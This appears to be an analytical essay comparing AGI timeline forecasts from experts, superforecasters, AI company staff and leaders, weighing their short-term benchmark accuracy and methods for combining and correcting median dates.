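*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date for AGI of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. The panel answered the question between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The definition of AGI required a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

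Both dates assume that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that AGI existed. Panelists estimated the chance of this before giving a date, and the median was 80% in both groups. With an 80% chance, the overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The experts' conditional probability was 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so their overall 50% date would be around 2057. This calculation treats the medians as if they all came from one person, but it shows why a forecaster shouldn't quote 2050 as the year by which the experts think AGI is more likely than not.

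For the same reason, the 17 years between the safety leaders' 2033 and the panel's 2050 do not measure a gap the way Grace's figures did. The panel's definition of AGI leaves out physical work, which should make its dates earlier, since several safety leaders said physical work had pushed their own dates later. But the AGI must also be on sale, beat strong professionals in every non-physical occupation, and convince most of the panel that it qualifies, which should make the dates later. The panel's experts also include people from AI companies, so they are not a group of outsiders.

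The comparison between experts and superforecasters is cleaner, because they answered the same question in the same weeks. The superforecasters, chosen for their forecasting record, gave a date three years earlier than the experts, who were chosen for their knowledge of AI and its effects. Both groups and the public also answered a narrower question about when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The superforecasters' median was 2028, the experts' 2030 and the public's 2037. The public gave the latest date here, unlike in Walsh's survey. Whether outsiders give earlier or later dates than experts seems to depend on the year, the question and which outsiders answer.

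The panel also repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale that ranks technologies by their effect on society. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the two groups halved in nine months because the superforecasters moved further. They may have moved further because the experts knew more and their information spread, or because a run of impressive AI news surprised sceptics more. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25.

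### Staff at an AI company

In October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), the most direct evidence on what people at an AGI company expect. The paper found that 91% of Anthropic's staff thought AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

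*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, describes the method. In August, 1,334 staff from every department answered an internal poll, and a polling company questioned 10,980 adults from a voluntary online panel. The analysis excluded adults who answered "don't know", who made up between 12% and 21% depending on the question. When the company polled a new sample of adults in September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery rose to 44%, a noticeable change in a month but small compared with the remaining gap to 91%.

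These percentages cannot be converted into a gap in years because they only give the share of people who expect something by a fixed date. An AI that makes one great discovery might still be unable to do many ordinary jobs, so predicting such a discovery is different from predicting human-level AI. The study also compares company staff with the public, whereas the 2015 gap was between two kinds of AI researcher. In a fairer test, staff at AGI companies and academic AI researchers would answer the same question in the same month, which did not happen in any of these surveys.

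However, the study offers a clue about why the two groups differ. They broadly agreed about what AI could already do, and in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. They disagreed mainly about how fast AI would improve and how much it would help. Among those who used AI at work, 59% of staff said it cut some tasks to a quarter of the time or less, compared with 26% of US adults.

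This could be the kind of knowledge Grace had in mind, since staff use the newest AI systems every day and may see where those systems are heading. But much of their work is software, which AI speeds up more than most jobs, so they may be generalising from an unusually favourable case. People who expected rapid progress also had more reason to join the company.

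## How accurate each group has been, and how to weigh its dates

If people who work towards AGI expect it early because they know more, they should also be better at predicting what AI will do next year. Nobody can yet score a forecast of human-level AI, but we can now check many short-term forecasts. The available tests compare people who expect AGI very soon with people who expect it somewhat later, or specialists with superforecasters, but none directly compares AGI researchers with other AI researchers.

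### One-year forecasts for 2025

AI Digest, which publishes a monthly AI newsletter, invited people to forecast how far AI would advance by the end of 2025, and 421 took part. According to Epoch AI, a research group that analysed the answers, half expected HLMI, as AI Impacts defines it, by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Nearly three-quarters reported some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less.

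| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is the human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
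| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The near-perfect forecast on FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it, and these errors largely cancelled out.

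The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but that explains only part of the error. The true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, and many participants expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling would have given $19.2 billion, far below the outcome. Even people who thought machines might outperform humans at everything within five years did not expect AI companies to grow this fast.

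Participants who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than the rest, but they were no more accurate. Their mean score on the five benchmarks was −0.014, compared with +0.059 for those who expected HLMI later. Individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2, and higher was better. If the two groups were equally accurate, a difference at least this large would occur by chance 39% of the time.

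This is only slight evidence against the idea that people who predict early dates know more. Half the participants expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040, so about four-fifths of the "later" group still expected it by 2040. Almost nobody in the survey shared the views of an AI researcher who expects human-level AI in 2080.

### Specialists against superforecasters

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 included more sceptics. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

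On AI they were not equal. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
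| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

For each result, the experts' probability was between two and four times the superforecasters'. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. That would be strong evidence if the results were independent, but all four depended on how fast language models improved. Someone who underestimated that would be wrong on all four, so the four results together may be little stronger evidence than one.

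The climate forecasts may be another reason for caution, because both groups were too optimistic and the domain experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts had expected $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the experts had expected 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million.

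Specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. We would expect this if specialists tend to be optimistic about their own field, as Tichy found, and AI happened to be a field where optimistic forecasts were more accurate. Better knowledge of AI may also have helped, but we can't tell from the tournament how much.

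### More recent misses

The Forecasting Research Institute's current panel has also been too cautious. In November and December 2025, the Institute asked the panel to predict the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years ahead of the median forecast.

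A reader pointed out that the benchmark then had only 15 hard problems, so each one was worth almost 7 percentage points. GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had each solved one, but together they had solved three, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total. The jump was therefore less dramatic than it looks in percentages, but the panel had still been too pessimistic. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 even higher, at 53%, perhaps because he counts a different model or set of problems.

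Something similar happened in spring 2026, when the panel forecast the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. Length here means the time a human expert would need. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that the evaluation group METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey had closed. The experts did no better than the superforecasters here.

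Published AI researchers, the closest modern equivalent of the "other AI researchers" of 2015, made a much larger error about mathematics. More than 1,000 of them answered a survey in December 2024, and Todd reports that their median date for AI solving a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow. But Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked an earlier set of these researchers' milestone forecasts and found six too early and six too late, mostly by small amounts.

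The leaders of AI companies, by contrast, expected progress too soon. Todd found that what they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months. He judges them only a little too optimistic, and more accurate than either the experts or the superforecasters. But unlike the panel, the leaders did not answer a fixed list of questions, so the result depends on which of their statements one scores.

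*AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027, made more precise predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. A later update raised this to about 75%, a pace at which something they expected in three years would take four. They were grading their own predictions, but the result was unfavorable to them. The scenario also followed the timeline they thought most likely, which Todd notes was earlier than their median date.

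Recent progress has therefore mostly been slower than the most optimistic insiders predicted but faster than everyone else expected, and the insiders were closer on these short-range questions.

### Why short-term accuracy does not settle the long-range dates

People who agree about next year's benchmark scores can still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median date for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. They disagree about how well benchmarks measure progress towards AGI. If Erdil is right, AI could reach every score that Lifland predicts and still be decades from replacing human workers, so the accuracy of their benchmark forecasts would not show whose AGI date to believe.

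RE-Bench shows how this can happen. Its tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, whereas real AI research involves huge bodies of code and many tasks at once. AI has passed the benchmark's human baseline, but that doesn't mean it can do a researcher's job. The writer Dwarkesh Patel has said that models become impressive as fast as people with early dates expect, but useful only as fast as people with late dates expect. However, customers paid far more for AI than even the early group had predicted, which counts against the second half of his remark.

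The tournament gives direct evidence that short-term accuracy is a poor guide to long-term views. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100, and every correlation was close to zero. These risk estimates are long-range judgements, like AGI dates, though of a different kind. A more relevant test will come in 2030, when the tournament scores a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

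It is also unclear how to use short-term errors to correct a long-term prediction. Suppose a company leader says something will take six months and it takes 18. The prediction was off by a year, or by a factor of three. If the same leader predicts AGI in five years, adding a year gives six years, while multiplying by three gives 15. The short-term record cannot show which correction is right, and the RAND review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that the field has no resolved forecasts to calibrate its methods on.

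### Ways to correct the dates

A forecaster can start by giving surveys more weight than volunteered statements, since people who expect human-level AI early have more reason to speak up. The evidence for doing so is thin. AI Impacts describes its comparison of the two as rough and did not control for most differences between them. Armstrong and Sotala also found later dates in surveys, but they compared recent statements with a survey from 1973.

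Surveys have a firmer advantage because their organisers know whom they asked and can check, as Grace and colleagues did, whether non-respondents differed from respondents. For public predictions, nobody has a list of everyone who might have announced a date for AGI but didn't.

The next correction is to count each group in proportion to its real size. Take the 2015 medians of 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers, and average them with different weights:

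| Weight on AGI researchers | Calculation | Combined date |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 × 2033 + 0.90 × 2051 | about 2049 |
| 45% | 0.45 × 2033 + 0.55 × 2051 | about 2043 |
| 90% | 0.90 × 2033 + 0.10 × 2051 | about 2035 |

The middle weight is the AGI researchers' share of the recent statements in the collection, 13 out of 29. Quoting the collection without adjusting it gives them roughly this weight, though it reflects only who happened to make a recorded prediction. The 10% weight is a guess at how much a small subfield should count. Applying it to Müller and Bostrom's medians for AGI conference-goers and the most-cited AI authors also gives 2049.

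The right weight depends on why the groups disagree. If the gap comes from selection alone, AGI researchers should count in proportion to their numbers. In the earlier example of 100 equally informed researchers, weighting the two groups' medians of 2036 and 2075 at 13% and 87% gives 2070, the median for all 100. If AGI researchers know something important that the others don't, it may be more sensible to give their dates a weight of 90%.

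If AGI researchers are over-optimistic about their own projects, it would be better to move their dates later before averaging. Moving the AGI median by 10 years, to 2043, and keeping the 45% weight gives about 2047. It is hard to know how far to move the dates, because AI Impacts puts the selection bias at decades but nobody has measured it. A forecaster also should not both cut the AGI group's weight and move its dates because of selection, since that would correct for the same bias twice.

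The recent record complicates any such shift because published researchers and the Institute's panel have both underestimated AI. A forecaster who corrects for known errors should probably move these groups' dates earlier as well, which would close some of the gap.

Averaging medians is cruder than combining everyone's full range of probabilities. Suppose one group gives AGI a 50% chance by 2033 and a 90% chance by 2040. A second group, weighted equally, gives it 20% by 2033, 30% by 2040 and 50% by 2051. The average of the two medians is 2042. Averaging the probabilities instead gives 35% by 2033 and 60% by 2040, so the combined 50% date is around 2037.

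Forecasters disagree on how to combine these ranges. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* calls the average of the probabilities reasonable but uses their median. The median conveniently gives the same curve whether one combines people's probabilities for each year or their years for each probability. Combining forecasts in some way is worthwhile, because the median forecast in the 2022 tournament was far more accurate than a typical participant's.

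All these methods consider only the date, without the reasoning behind it. Grace told 80,000 Hours that such guesses are only weak evidence, and that there might be much better ways to forecast technology. One improvement is to ask forecasters for reasons that other people can check. Some AI Digest participants gave low forecasts for Cybench because they thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking benchmark. That reason turned out to be wrong, so anyone who relied on it can now revise their forecasts.

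Todd did this with his own forecasts. He was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't appreciated that, on the curve these scores tend to follow, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. He says his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes.

A forecaster could ask people who give long-range dates what they would expect to see before AGI. The RAND review suggests that the assumptions behind late dates would need revising if AI could complete weeks-long software projects on its own or automated more than half of AI research. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 can say in advance whether they accept those as signs to revise their assumptions, and which other signs they would look for.

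### Whether to defer to insiders

The best argument for trusting people at AI companies is that they can see unreleased models. They know which training methods have worked and which have failed, and they may already be using a product that will come out next year. Their leaders' recent record is also better than that of the experts and superforecasters who lacked this access. Their dates are some of the most current evidence available and should count for more than just another opinion.

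Company leaders raise money on the belief that AGI is near, and many of their employees would gain from it too. This is a good reason to distrust a leader's announcement, but a weaker reason to distrust what staff report in an internal poll. If the motive to exaggerate were overwhelming, the leaders' short-term predictions should have been much further off than they were.

A more serious objection is that the insiders' advantage may not last long. If a company releases a model a few months after its staff first use it, outsiders can soon see most of what the staff saw and change their dates. Early access could then explain why insiders are a few months ahead, but not why they would keep expecting AGI ten or twenty years sooner than everyone else. A lasting gap of that size would need another cause, such as research the companies never publish or a different reading of the same evidence.

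Defenders of the insiders can reply that outsiders' dates have been moving earlier, though a run of surprising progress would have the same effect. The RAND review adds that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will come, so inside access evidently doesn't settle the question. It seems reasonable to give insiders a lot of weight on what AI will do in the next year or two, and less on later dates.

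The same review recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Independent forecasters usually have less access, but a survey could question outside evaluators who are given employee-like access to a company's unreleased models. None of these surveys tried this. The evaluators could give their dates before they gain access and again some months later, while similar evaluators without access answer the same questions. If only the dates of those with access moved earlier, they had probably learned something that outsiders did not know. If both groups gave equally early dates from the start, selection would more likely explain those dates.

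Such evaluators would still have some bias. Many may have chosen the work because they already expected powerful AI soon, though this would show in their first set of dates. They would also depend on the company for continued access. And there would be so few of them that one or two people could move the median by years.
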